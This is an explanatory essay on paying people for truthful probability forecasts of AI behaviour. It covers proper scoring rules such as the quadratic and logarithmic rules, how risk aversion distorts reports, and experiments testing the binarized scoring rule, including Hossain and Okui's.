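# Paying people for truthful forecasts of AI behaviour

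## What a truthful forecast of AI behaviour is and how a scoring rule rewards it

A forecast of AI behaviour is a person's prediction of what an artificial intelligence system will do, such as whether it will solve a task, which option it will choose, whether it will misbehave, or when it will reach some level of ability. Researchers collect these forecasts to learn how well people understand AI systems, and AI companies ask their own staff similar questions when they judge what a new model can do. Some of them pay for the answers, and how they pay can change what people tell them. Experimental economists have studied this problem for decades under the name of belief elicitation. They look for payment rules that are incentive-compatible, meaning that a person earns most, on average, by stating what she really thinks.

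Suppose a researcher asks for the chance that ChatGPT will solve a certain geometry problem. A forecaster recalls how it has done on similar problems and is about 70% sure that it will succeed. That 70% is her belief. The number she writes down is her report, which may well differ from her belief because she likes round numbers or wants to look decisive. The researcher then gives ChatGPT the problem and checks its answer, a step called the resolution of the forecast. This establishes the outcome, which by convention is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

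A forecast is truthful when it matches what the forecaster believes. A truthful forecast can still be badly wrong, as when someone sincerely gives ChatGPT a 70% chance of solving a problem that it never solves. Truthfulness also does not guarantee calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of elicitation methods, defines truthfulness by what the subject believes, regardless of the facts.

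Nobody can observe a person's belief directly to check it against their report, so economists define beliefs through choices. *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), a set of lecture notes by the economist P.J. Healy, defines a 70% belief in an event as being indifferent between receiving a sum of money if the event occurs and holding a lottery ticket with a 70% chance of winning the same sum. A payment rule is meant to get people to report that percentage truthfully.

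### One run or many

Forecasts of AI behaviour can be checked more quickly and more often than most forecasts. An election happens only once, and a question about the economy in ten years takes ten years to resolve, but a researcher can give ChatGPT the geometry problem the same afternoon and repeat it a hundred times. Schlag and colleagues note that household surveys, by contrast, typically cannot pay for truthful answers because the people running them have no immediate way to verify what respondents say.

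The question about ChatGPT is not yet precise. The name has covered a series of OpenAI models over the years. A small change in the wording of the prompt, the text that a user types in, can change the answer. Language models also usually pick each next word partly at random, a step known as sampling, so the same version given the same prompt may solve the problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Before anyone can score a forecast, the researcher has to fix the target quantity by specifying the version, the prompt, and whether the forecast concerns a single run or the share of successes over many runs.

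The choice between asking about one run and asking about many affects what a forecaster must report. Suppose one forecaster thinks ChatGPT has a 70% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, independently of the others. Another thinks there is a 70% chance that the problem is easy for ChatGPT, so that it always succeeds, and a 30% chance that it is too hard, so that it always fails. Both should answer 70% for a single run. Over a hundred runs, the first expects about seventy successes, while the second expects either a hundred or none. A belief about the share of successes is a whole distribution, so the researcher must decide whether to ask for its mean, its median or its most likely value, each of which needs its own payment rule.

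In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a web page of ready-made question forms, Healy therefore recommends asking for the probability of one randomly chosen case. Healy's example is cooperation among people in an experiment, but the advice applies equally well to a run picked at random from a hundred runs of a model. In theory, the binomial distribution links the two kinds of answer. But Healy cites work by Leo and Stelnicki in which people's beliefs did not follow it, so a researcher who has asked one question cannot safely compute the answer to the other.

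### Why paying for a correct guess is not enough

The simplest method is to pay people for guessing right. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) did this with 119 students in Zurich in *Human control redressed*. The participants first played thirty rounds of a computer game about landing a spaceship on the moon. They then watched the first half to three quarters of recorded landings, some by a trained AI and some by a human, and guessed whether each would succeed. A correct guess earned eight points and a wrong one earned none. The experimenters paid out two randomly drawn landings at one Swiss franc per point. Because the landings were recorded, their outcomes were fixed before anyone made a forecast. Participants who knew whether they were watching the AI or the human guessed right on 61.6% of the AI's successful landings and 69.8% of the human's. For failed landings, the figures were 54.2%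 for the AI and 65.9% for the human.

This payment gives people a good reason to name the outcome they think is more likely, but no way to show how much more likely they think it is. A student who was 55% sure of a safe landing and one who was 95% sure would both answer "success", so the guesses show only how often people favoured the correct outcome. That was enough to tell which of two players is easier to predict, but a researcher who wants people's probabilities needs a payment that varies with the probability they state.

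A scoring rule is a formula S(r, x) that turns a report r and an outcome x into a score. A forecaster with belief p expects, on average, a score of p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0). *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definitions. A rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Paying for a correct guess is proper but not strictly proper. If the forecaster's belief is 70%, every report above 50% has the same 70% chance of earning the prize, so the forecaster has no incentive to choose the honest one among them.

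### The quadratic rule

The most widely used strictly proper rule is the quadratic rule,

S(r, x) = 1 − (x − r)².

The forecaster starts with a full score of 1 and loses the square of the distance between her report and what happened. If ChatGPT solves the problem she gets 1 − (1 − r)², and if it fails she gets 1 − r². With belief p, her expected score is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p + 2pr − r².

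To find the best report, differentiate with respect to r and set the result to zero: 2p − 2r = 0, so r = p. The second derivative is −2, which makes this a maximum. Completing the square shows more, because the same expression equals

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain she is about the event, and her report cannot change it. The term (r − p)² is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when her report equals her belief and grows with the square of the distance between them.

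Suppose the researcher pays one dollar times the score, and the forecaster believes ChatGPT has a 70% chance of succeeding. The table compares her pay under the quadratic rule with her average pay under a linear rule that looks just as reasonable, where she gets r dollars if ChatGPT succeeds and 1 − r dollars if it fails.

| Report | Quadratic, if solved | Quadratic, if not solved | Quadratic, average | Linear, average |
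|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75¢ | 75¢ | 75¢ | 50¢ |
| 60% | 84¢ | 64¢ | 78¢ | 54¢ |
| 70% | 91¢ | 51¢ | 79¢ | 58¢ |
| 80% | 96¢ | 36¢ | 78¢ | 62¢ |
| 90% | 99¢ | 19¢ | 75¢ | 66¢ |
| 100% | 100¢ | 0¢ | 70¢ | 70¢ |

Under the linear rule, the average payment is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r, where p is the forecaster's belief and r is the report. This is a straight line in r, so a forecaster whose belief is above 50% earns the most on average by reporting 100%, and one whose belief is below 50% does so by reporting 0%. The linear rule therefore reveals no more about the forecaster's belief than paying for a correct guess does.

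Under the linear rule, raising the report by one percentage point gains a cent if ChatGPT succeeds and loses a cent if it fails. A forecaster who is 70% sure of success therefore expects to gain from every extra point, all the way to 100%. Under the quadratic rule, each extra point gains less and loses more as the report goes up. Moving from 70% to 71% gains 0.59 cents if ChatGPT succeeds and loses 1.41 cents if it fails, which is roughly break-even for this forecaster. Raising the report therefore increases the forecaster's expected payment only until it reaches 70%.

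Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published the rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to deal with this kind of gaming. He complained that forecasters graded by their superiors often found it easier to study the grading system than the weather, and would then forecast something other than what they expected. Brier's score is a penalty, so lower is better. In his example of ten forecasts of rain or no rain, the actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another, and who put 30% on rain every time because it rained on three of the ten days, would have scored 0.42. Brier's version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. Many later authors halve it, so a reported "Brier score" of 0.2 could be on either scale.

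### The logarithmic rule and Savage's curve

The quadratic rule has rivals. The best known is the logarithmic rule, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to a 1952 paper by I.J. Good. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened: ln r if ChatGPT succeeds, ln(1 − r) if it fails. The expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its derivative, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, so this rule is strictly proper too. The cost of misreporting is

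p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)],

a quantity that information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most for probabilities near zero or one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that a model will delete a user's files, but she rounds this down to zero. Under a one-dollar quadratic rule, rounding lowers her expected payment by a hundredth of a cent. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected loss is infinite, because she scores minus infinity if the model does delete the files. Experimenters can't collect an infinite fine, so they have to cap the penalty, even though a severe one seems attractive for rare and serious misbehaviour. Schlag and colleagues point out that a capped rule is no longer strictly proper.

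Both rules are cases of one construction. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that every proper rule for a yes-or-no event corresponds to a convex function, that is, a curve that bends upwards. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), John McCarthy had given a general characterisation for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery later completed the theory for general ones. For two outcomes, and with G′ for the slope of the curve G, their version reads

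S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

On a graph of the forecaster's expected pay against her belief, each report is a straight line from its payment for failure, at a belief of 0, to its payment for success, at a belief of 1. Under the quadratic rule, the line for a report of 80% runs from 36 cents to 96 cents. A rule is proper if all these lines are tangents of one convex curve, each touching it at the belief that matches the report. The curve then shows the expected pay from reporting truthfully, and because a convex curve never runs below its tangents, no other report has a higher expected pay. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 80% expects 78 cents, instead of the 79 she would expect from reporting 70%. For the quadratic rule the curve is G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). Any other strictly convex curve gives another strictly proper rule, and the gap between curve and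 tangent is always the expected pay she loses by misreporting.

### One cent for ten points

That gap is small. With a one-dollar prize, a report ten percentage points away from the forecaster's belief costs her an average of (0.10)² of a dollar, or one cent. A five-point difference costs a quarter of a cent. Even a forecaster who is 70% sure but reports 50%, as if she knew nothing, loses only four cents on average. The proof shows that honesty earns the most on average, but not that forecasters would notice the difference. A liking for round numbers or a reluctance to think for another minute could easily outweigh a cent.

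A better formula does not remove the problem. The cost of misreporting grows faster near the truth when the curve G bends more sharply there, and Healy shows that a fixed prize limits the total bending. If all payments lie between zero and one dollar, every line in the picture has a slope between −1 and 1, so the slope of the curve can rise by at most 2 as the belief goes from 0 to 1. The quadratic rule spreads this increase evenly, with a second derivative of 2 everywhere. A rule that penalises misreports more heavily than the quadratic rule does around some beliefs must penalise them more lightly around others. Schlag and colleagues prove a closely related result and offer it as a justification for the quadratic rule.

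Larger payments increase the penalty for misreporting. At a hundred dollars, a report ten points away from what the forecaster believes costs them a dollar on average. But larger payments also give people more reason to avoid risk, which pulls reports towards the middle, so raising the stakes may make reports less truthful. The survey by Schlag and colleagues describes an experiment by Armantier and Treich in which reports under the quadratic rule were significantly less biased when the payoffs were low.

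Weak incentives also affect how much evidence people gather. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) considers an expert who must predict tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can flip it today as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per flip. The paper derives an index of how large an error each proper rule leaves in her estimate, and finds the single rule that does best on it. A forecaster who can test a model before predicting its next run is in much the same position. Suppose the model solves a task 70% of the time, and she reports the share of successes in her own n trial runs. Under the one-dollar quadratic rule, her sampling error costs her 0.21/n dollars on average, which is 2.1 cents after ten runs and 1.05 cents after twenty, so the second ten runs earn her about a cent. If each run takes her a minute, she will stop early, and her report will be truthful but imprecise.

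### What the proof takes for granted

The two-line derivation of r = p rests on six assumptions about the forecaster and the situation. The cases in the following sections test these assumptions.

- She is risk-neutral, meaning that she values a gamble at its average payoff. A report of 50% under the quadratic rule pays 75 cents whatever happens. An honest 70% pays four cents more on average but leaves her with 51 cents if ChatGPT fails. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, calls the quadratic rule the workhorse of the field and names this as its problem: a risk-averse person can remove the risk by reporting equal probabilities. Most would go only part of the way. If a forecaster's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, her best report at a belief of 70% is about 65%. One remedy, the binarized scoring rule, turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize.

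- She has no other stake in the outcome. Someone who has bet on ChatGPT's success, or owns shares that will rise with it, can report too low a probability, so that the forecast pays better in the event that the bet fails. Economists call this hedging. It needs risk aversion to work: for a risk-neutral person who cannot influence the result, the bet adds the same expected amount whatever she reports. For people in general the difficulty goes deep. Schlag and colleagues cite proofs by Kadane and Winkler and by Karni and Safra that with such a stake proper scoring rules for the probability of an event no longer exist.

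- She understands the rule, and can put a number on what she believes. Few people would work out from a formula with a square in it that honesty is best. Some experimenters simply assure participants that it is and offer the proof on request, while others let them choose from a list of bets. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, argue that a rule should have to pass a test of behaviour as well as one of theory: people must in fact report truthfully under it.

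- The organiser pays her in proportion to the score. Multiplying all scores by a positive number or adding a constant does no harm. A contest does. If a hundred people forecast one task and only the best score wins money, an honest 70% loses to anyone who wrote 90% when the model succeeds, and to anyone who wrote 50% when it fails. She has to aim for first place, and an extreme report is often the way there.

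- Somebody will establish the outcome, and she expects to collect her pay when they do. For a geometry problem this is easy. For the question whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation that has not arisen, there may never be an outcome to score. Some methods replace it with other people's answers, which is peer-based resolution, and the case for honesty then depends on what each forecaster expects the others to write.

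- Her report affects neither the outcome nor any decision she cares about. A forecaster who also writes the prompt can predict certain failure, write a hopeless prompt and collect the full dollar. Where a company uses staff forecasts to decide whether to release a model, an employee who wants the release, or dreads it, has a motive next to which one cent for ten points is negligible.

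## The Hossain and Okui experiment on paying forecasters in lottery tickets

The derivation of r = p assumed that the forecaster cares only about her average pay. Most people also care about how much their pay can vary. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, point to systematic evidence that people act this way even at the small stakes usual in laboratories. One remedy is to pay forecasters in lottery tickets instead of money. The economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui compared the two kinds of payment in an experiment with students at Hokkaido University in Japan.

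### How risk aversion changes a report

Economists describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function u(z), which stands for her satisfaction from receiving z dollars. For a risk-averse person this function is concave, so each further cent adds less satisfaction than the one before. Under the one-dollar quadratic rule, a forecaster with belief p chooses the report r that maximises

p · u(a) + (1 − p) · u(b), where a = 1 − (1 − r)² and b = 1 − r².

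Here a is her pay if ChatGPT solves the problem and b is her pay if it fails. Differentiating with respect to r and setting the result to zero gives p(1 − r)u′(a) = (1 − p)r u′(b), which rearranges to

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(a)/u′(b).

The left side is the odds she reports, and p/(1 − p) is the odds she believes. A risk-neutral forecaster values every cent equally, so the last fraction is 1 and her report is honest. If a risk-averse forecaster reports more than 50%, she will be richer when ChatGPT succeeds than when it fails, so an extra cent is worth less to her after a success. The fraction is then below 1, and she reports lower odds than she believes. If she reports less than 50%, the effect is reversed and her report is too high.

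Suppose her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money and she is 80% sure that ChatGPT will succeed. The condition becomes

r³(2 − r) / [(1 − r)³(1 + r)] = 16,

and its solution is r = 0.737, so she reports about 74%. An honest 80% would pay her 96 cents or 36 cents, and 84 cents on average. Reporting 74% pays 93 cents or 45 cents, and 83.6 cents on average. She gives up less than half a cent to bring the two payments twelve cents closer together. With a belief of 20% she would report about 26%. Harrison and colleagues give a similar example, in which a belief of 30% becomes a report of 34%.

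Reports drift towards 50% because the risk disappears there. The two payments differ by 2r − 1 dollars, so every point towards 50% narrows the gap by two cents. The first point of misreporting costs the forecaster only a hundredth of a cent on average, so anyone who dislikes risk at all will shade her report a little. But she will not go all the way to 50% unless her utility function has a kink, because close to 50% the gamble is so small that even a very cautious person would rather keep some of the expected gain.

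A researcher who receives a report of 74% therefore can't tell whether the forecaster believes 74% or believes 80% and shaded the report toward 50%. Averaging over many forecasters doesn't help if most of them are risk averse. As a group they would seem to underrate ChatGPT on problems it usually solves and overrate it on problems it usually fails, even if each had the right probability in mind.

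It is natural to look for another formula that avoids this. Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that there is none, as long as the report and the outcome fix the payment in money. Honesty would require, at r = p,

u′(S(p, 1)) / u′(S(p, 0)) = −(1 − p)S′(p, 0) / [p S′(p, 1)],

where S′ is the change in the payment as the report rises. The payment rule alone fixes the right side. The left side depends on the person, because two people who value money differently will have different ratios whenever the two payments differ. The researcher has one observation, the outcome, with which to discipline a forecaster whose belief and utility function are both unknown.

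### A prize and a random number

The solution is to let the report change only the forecaster's chance of winning a prize, not the size of the prize. Hossain and Okui (2013) set out a general method for this in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. It has five steps when applied to the ChatGPT question.

1. The forecaster reports a probability r, say 80%.
2. The researcher gives ChatGPT the problem and records the outcome x as 1 or 0.
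3. The researcher computes the squared error (x − r)², which is 0.04 if ChatGPT succeeded and 0.64 if it failed.
4. A computer draws a number K between 0 and 1. Every value is equally likely, and the draw has nothing to do with the report or the outcome.
5. If the squared error is below K, the forecaster wins a fixed prize. Otherwise she gets a smaller prize, or nothing.

A number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a 96% chance of exceeding 0.04 and a 36% chance of exceeding 0.64. These are the scores from the quadratic rule, as percentages instead of cents. A forecaster who really is 80% sure has an overall chance of winning the prize of 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%.

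To see why her attitude to risk drops out, call the prizes A and B, with A the better one, and let W(r) be her chance of winning A when she reports r. Her expected utility is

W(r) · u(A) + [1 − W(r)] · u(B) = u(B) + W(r) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Her report affects only W(r) in this expression. Since she prefers A to B, the term in square brackets is positive, so she does best by making W(r) as large as possible. Under the quadratic rule, W(r) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², which is largest at r = p. Risk aversion doesn't change this result, because it depends on how u curves across three or more amounts of money, and here there are only two prizes.

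This also makes it safer to raise the stakes. A ten-point misreport lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, whatever the prize. Raising the prize from $1 to $100 therefore increases the expected cost of that misreport from one cent to one dollar and, in theory, gives no one a reason to move their forecast towards 50%.

The researcher can replace the squared error in step 3 with any other measure of error. As Hossain and Okui showed in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), the working paper behind the article, the forecaster's best report is then the number that minimises the expected error. This number is the mean of her beliefs under the squared error and the median under the absolute error. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that ChatGPT will succeed in all of a hundred runs and a 30% chance that it will fail in all of them. If asked for the share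 of successes, she should report 70% under the squared error and 100% under the absolute error.

The proof requires the range of the random draw to cover the largest possible error. This is easy for a probability, because the squared error never exceeds 1. For a quantity with no upper limit, such as the number of hours a model will take to do a job, no range covers every possible error. Hossain and Okui show that, if very large values are unlikely enough, the best report approaches the mean of the forecaster's beliefs as the researcher widens the range. If those beliefs are symmetric around their mean, the mean is exactly the best report for any sufficiently wide range.

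### Where people must combine two chances into one

The argument requires only that the forecaster's belief behaves like a probability and that she always prefers a higher chance of the better prize, so it holds even if she doesn't maximize expected utility. Many people, for example, give a 1% chance more weight than it deserves. In the model called rank-dependent utility, the better prize gets a weight w(W), which increases with the chance W of winning it, and the worse prize gets the rest. The weight is still largest when W is largest, so she still does best by reporting her true belief.

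Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, needs an extra condition. In its original form, winning gets the weight w(W) and losing gets w(1 − W), and these weights need not add up to one. If losers are also paid, a higher chance of winning might therefore make the lottery look worse. Hossain and Okui rule this out by requiring that losers receive nothing or lose money.

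All these theories rely on the same assumption about how a forecaster combines two sources of uncertainty. The 84% in the example combines her own judgement that ChatGPT has an 80% chance with the known odds of the computer's draw. The proof assumes that she treats these two stages exactly as she would treat a single ticket with an 84% chance. Economists call this the reduction of compound lotteries, and Harrison and colleagues list it among the conditions for the method to work.

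A forecaster might not do this. A report of 50% gives her a 75% chance of the prize whatever ChatGPT does, while an honest report of 80% gives her either 96% or 36%. If she distrusts her own judgement, she may prefer the guaranteed 75% chance for the same reason that a risk-averse person likes a guaranteed 75 cents. If she valued each chance by its square root before averaging, the algebra would match the earlier example, and she would again report 74%. Healy proves that the assumption is necessary. If honesty is best for a person under every rescaled version of the binarized quadratic rule, that person must reduce compound lotteries.

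### Lottery tickets before Hossain and Okui

The idea is much older than its name. C.A.B. Smith described payment in lottery tickets in 1961, in a paper on consistency in statistical inference. According to Schlag and van der Weele, Smith said he had adapted it from Leonard Savage's 1954 book, while Savage credited Smith in 1971. In 1979 Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf were the first to use such tickets in an experiment, which studied bargaining. Allen (1987), in *Discovering Personal Probabilities When Utility Functions are Unknown*, applied them to scoring rules, so that a researcher did not need to know the expert's utility function. In 1990 Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page used a quadratic rule that paid in lottery tickets in an experiment on how people pool information. For the probability of a single event, the binarized rule is equivalent to Allen's.

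Hossain and Okui's theoretical contribution was thus the generality of the method, but there was also doubt about whether it would work in practice. Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink had reported in 1999 that people paid in lottery tickets strayed further from risk-neutral behaviour than people paid in money. According to Harrison and colleagues, the consensus at the time was that such procedures worked in theory but not with real people.

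### Karni's choice between a bet and a lottery

Edi Karni published a different method in 2009, which David Grether and Charles Holt had each suggested earlier and less formally. It also pays a fixed prize but doesn't use the squared error. The forecaster reports a probability r, and the computer draws a number k between 0 and 1. If r is at least k, she gets a bet that pays the prize if ChatGPT solves the problem. If r is below k, she gets a lottery that pays the same prize with probability k.

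Suppose she is 70% sure of success. If she reports 80% and the computer draws 75%, she keeps a bet she thinks has a 70% chance of winning and misses a lottery with a 75% chance. If she reports 60% and the computer draws 65%, she gets a lottery with a 65% chance and gives up the bet she thinks has a 70% chance. If the draw falls outside the gap between her belief and her report, misreporting changes nothing. Misreporting in either direction can therefore only hurt her, and she can see this without multiplying probabilities.

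Healy (2020) writes in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* that experimenters often find such mechanisms confusing to explain and so don't trust them. (BDM stands for Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who invented the original method for measuring what people would pay for a good.) Healy suggests presenting the method as a list of simple choices. On row 70, for instance, the forecaster chooses between a prize if ChatGPT succeeds and a 70% chance of the same prize. The experimenter picks one row at random and pays her according to her choice on it. Healy defines her belief as the probability at which she switches from the bet on ChatGPT to the lottery. Honesty then requires only that she never choose the option she likes less on any row, a much weaker demand than reducing compound lotteries.

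The price is a weaker incentive. Under Karni's method her chance of winning is

pr + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2,

so a ten-point misreport costs her half a percentage point, compared with a full point under the binarized rule. A researcher can make up for that by doubling the difference between winning and losing.

Hao and Houser (2011), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, tried two forms of Karni's method on 130 participants at George Mason University. Each participant knew that bag A held two white chips out of ten, or in other cases three, and that bag B held between one and nine white chips. Drawing a white chip paid $10, and drawing a black one paid $1. In one form, participants named a number. They drew from bag A if their number was higher than the number of white chips in bag B, and from bag B otherwise. In the other form, a screen counted up from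 one. Participants could leave at any time and draw from bag B, but if the count passed the number of white chips in bag B before they left, they had to draw from bag A.

The counting screen produced more accurate beliefs, partly because people were more likely to use the best strategy and partly because the count ended before some careless answers could be given. The second advantage may not carry over to other questions. Hao and Houser tested true probabilities of 20% and 30%, and they calculate that if careless answers are spread evenly over the range, this advantage arises only below 50%. The screen also doesn't reveal the exact belief of anyone whose count stops early, which is a drawback when forecasts are hard to get.

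### What Hossain and Okui did

The October 2010 version of Hossain and Okui's working paper describes the experiment in full. They recruited 153 undergraduates and showed them virtual urns, each holding 100 red, blue and black balls. The students reported the probability that a randomly drawn ball would be a certain colour. The computer told them exactly how many balls of each colour were in the urn, so if 80 were red, any report for red other than 80% was clearly wrong.

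The students first stated what five lotteries were worth to them, and Hossain and Okui counted how often each student valued a lottery at or below its average payoff. The students then practised for ten unpaid periods, and after each one they saw what both rules would have paid them. Two paid periods followed, one under each rule, in random order. Everyone started with 1,000 yen. Under the binarized rule, the student gained 600 yen if the squared error was below the random draw and lost 200 yen otherwise. Under the quadratic rule, the student received 600 yen minus 800 times the squared error. A given report earns the same average payment under both rules, since 600 × (1 − e) − 200 × e = 600 − 800e for a squared error e. The session took about an hour and paid around 1,745 yen, then about 21 US dollars.

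The squared distance between report and true probability averaged 170 squared percentage points under the quadratic rule and 106 under the binarized rule. If the two rules were equally accurate, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Hossain and Okui take the square root of the difference of 64 and conclude that reports were on average eight points closer to the truth under the binarized rule. That overstates the effect, because the square root of a difference between two averages is not a distance. Taking the square root of each average separately gives a typical error of 13.0 points under the quadratic rule and 10.3 under the binarized rule, an improvement of 2.7 points.

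They also fitted a straight line relating reports to true probabilities under each rule. If everyone were honest, the slope would be 1, and a pull towards 50% would lower it. The slope was 0.84 under the quadratic rule and 0.92 under the binarized rule. The lines differ mainly at low probabilities. When the true probability is 20%, the fitted report is about 25% under the quadratic rule and 21% under the binarized rule, while at 80% it is about 76% under both. Even under the binarized rule, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that reports matched the true probabilities.

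Of the results, the link with risk attitudes bears most directly on the theory. Under the quadratic rule, which paid in money, more cautious students shaded their reports more, and each additional cautious answer in the lottery task was associated with a slope lower by 0.056. Under the binarized rule, which paid in chances of winning a prize, the corresponding figure was 0.016, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

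Hossain and Okui ran a second experiment, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, as a check on the theory. Over forty rounds, half of them under each rule, 62 students predicted a company's earnings from ten analysts' forecasts. The possible earnings were spread symmetrically around the best estimate, so erring to one side was as bad as erring to the other. A risk-averse person therefore had no reason to move her prediction away from the best estimate, even under the quadratic rule. The theory predicts no difference between the rules in this case, and Hossain and Okui found none.

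The main experiment has weaknesses. The students read the instructions for both rules together, so they may have guessed what the experimenters were looking for, and each student gave only one paid report per rule. Hossain and Okui also excluded some reports, and analysed 276 of a possible 306. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, list the exclusion criteria from the published article. One criterion removed reports more than 20 percentage points from the true probability, unless they lay between the true probability and 50%. If the true probability was 80%, for example, a report of 55% was kept but a report of 45% was removed. This criterion keeps the kind of error that risk aversion causes and discards other errors of similar size. Hossain and Okui report in the working paper that several other criteria led to the same conclusions.

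### Two further tests

Erkal and colleagues ran a version that avoids these problems. They had 120 participants in Melbourne, analysed only the first rule each person faced, and dropped no one. Participants reported on five urns of 100 balls, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 were red. The researchers used a separate task to measure risk attitudes and classed 72 participants as risk averse.

With the even urn excluded, risk-averse participants missed the true probability by an average of 15 points under the quadratic rule and 9 under the binarized rule. Their reports were 19 points from 50% under the quadratic rule and 25 under the binarized rule. Among risk-neutral participants, the rules did not differ significantly. Theory predicts both results, and the contrast between the two groups is stronger evidence than a difference in overall accuracy, which could also arise if one rule were simply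 easier to understand. Theory also predicts that risk-loving people will report too far from 50% under the quadratic rule. The 17 risk-loving participants leaned that way, but the difference between the rules was not significant in so small a group.

However, honest reports on those four urns would have been 32.5 percentage points from 50% on average. Paying in lottery tickets moved the risk-averse participants' reports about as far from 50% as everyone else's, but all of them were still much closer to 50% than honest reports would have been.

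Harrison and colleagues tested a situation closer to forecasting an AI, because their 138 participants did not know the odds. Participants watched a bingo cage with 100 red and white balls spin ten times, then gave a single report of how likely a ball drawn from it was to be red. The quadratic rule paid 68 of them up to $50, and paid the other 70 in points that became their percentage chance of winning $50. Reports were 14.2 percentage points from 50% when the rule paid money and 18.7 when it paid chances. In the session where the cage held 17 red balls, the average report was 34% for money and 31% for chances. The average for chances falls to 27% without one participant who reported 100%.

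| Experiment | What participants knew | Typical miss, paid in money | Typical miss, paid in chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and Okui | Exact odds | 13.0 points | 10.3 points |
| Erkal and colleagues | Exact odds | 13 points | 10 points |
| Harrison and colleagues | A glimpse of the balls | 15.2 points | 12.8 points |

The first row shows the square root of the average squared error and the other two show the average absolute error, so the levels aren't strictly comparable. The improvement is similar in all three rows, at two to three points, or between a sixth and a quarter of the original error. In the first two experiments, people who could read the right answer off the screen still missed it by about ten points under the binarized rule. Risk aversion can't explain that error if the rule works as intended, and Danz and colleagues later found evidence that the rule itself leads people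 to misreport.

### Measuring risk attitudes and correcting the reports

Instead of changing the payment, a researcher can keep the quadratic rule and undo the distortion afterwards. If the forecaster's utility function is known, this takes one line, because the condition for her best report can be solved for her belief:

p/(1 − p) = r/(1 − r) × u′(b)/u′(a).

For the forecaster with square-root utility, a report of 74% turns back into a belief of 80%.

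In 2009, Theo Offerman, Joep Sonnemans, Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker proposed a way to do this without assuming a particular formula for u. Each person first reports on many events with known probabilities, under the quadratic rule. If someone reports 74% whenever the true probability is 80%, the researcher treats a later 74% from that person as 80%. This corrects for distorted weighting of probabilities as well as risk aversion.

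Hossain and Okui object that the first stage takes time and is not possible everywhere. They also doubt that a person's attitude to risk is the same in both stages, and the correction is wrong if it isn't. The method is built for probabilities, and it is unclear how to extend it to a mean or a median. Also, if a very cautious person answers 50% for every known probability between 40% and 60%, no correction can recover which of those probabilities she has in mind when she says 50% about ChatGPT.

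Steffen Andersen, John Fountain, Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström use statistics to estimate the utility function and people's beliefs together, from their reports and their choices between lotteries. This gives a margin of error for each estimated belief, which the lottery-ticket method does not. But it requires much more data, and the researcher must choose a mathematical form for the utility function.

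Harrison and colleagues applied this correction to their own data, so the two remedies can be compared. They took the risk attitudes from lottery choices that other people in the same population had made in earlier studies, so the correction is for the group and not for each individual. In the session with 17 red balls, the corrected belief of those paid in money was 30.2%, against an average report of 26.8% from those paid in chances. In two other sessions the figures were 62% against 65.8%, and 70.8% against 75.8%. None of these differences is statistically significant, but with so few people per session, this only mildly supports either method. In all three sessions, the corrected beliefs were closer to 50% than the reports from people paid in chances.

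### Payments tailored to a known attitude to risk

If the researcher knows the forecaster's utility function in advance, she can also build the correction into the payment. For square-root utility, the researcher pays the square of the quadratic score, so a report of 80% pays 92 or 13 cents instead of 96 or 36. The forecaster's satisfaction is the square root of her pay, which is the quadratic score, so she does best by reporting honestly. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, trace the general form of this method to a 2010 paper by Fang and colleagues.

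Liu and Saona's paper, dated November 2026, is purely theoretical. They find a counterpart to Savage's curve for forecasters with exponential utility, u(z) = −e^(−θz), where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. If one replaces each payment s with e^(−θs), a rule is proper for them exactly when the transformed payments are tangents to a positive concave curve. As θ shrinks to zero, such rules approach ones that are proper for a risk-neutral person.

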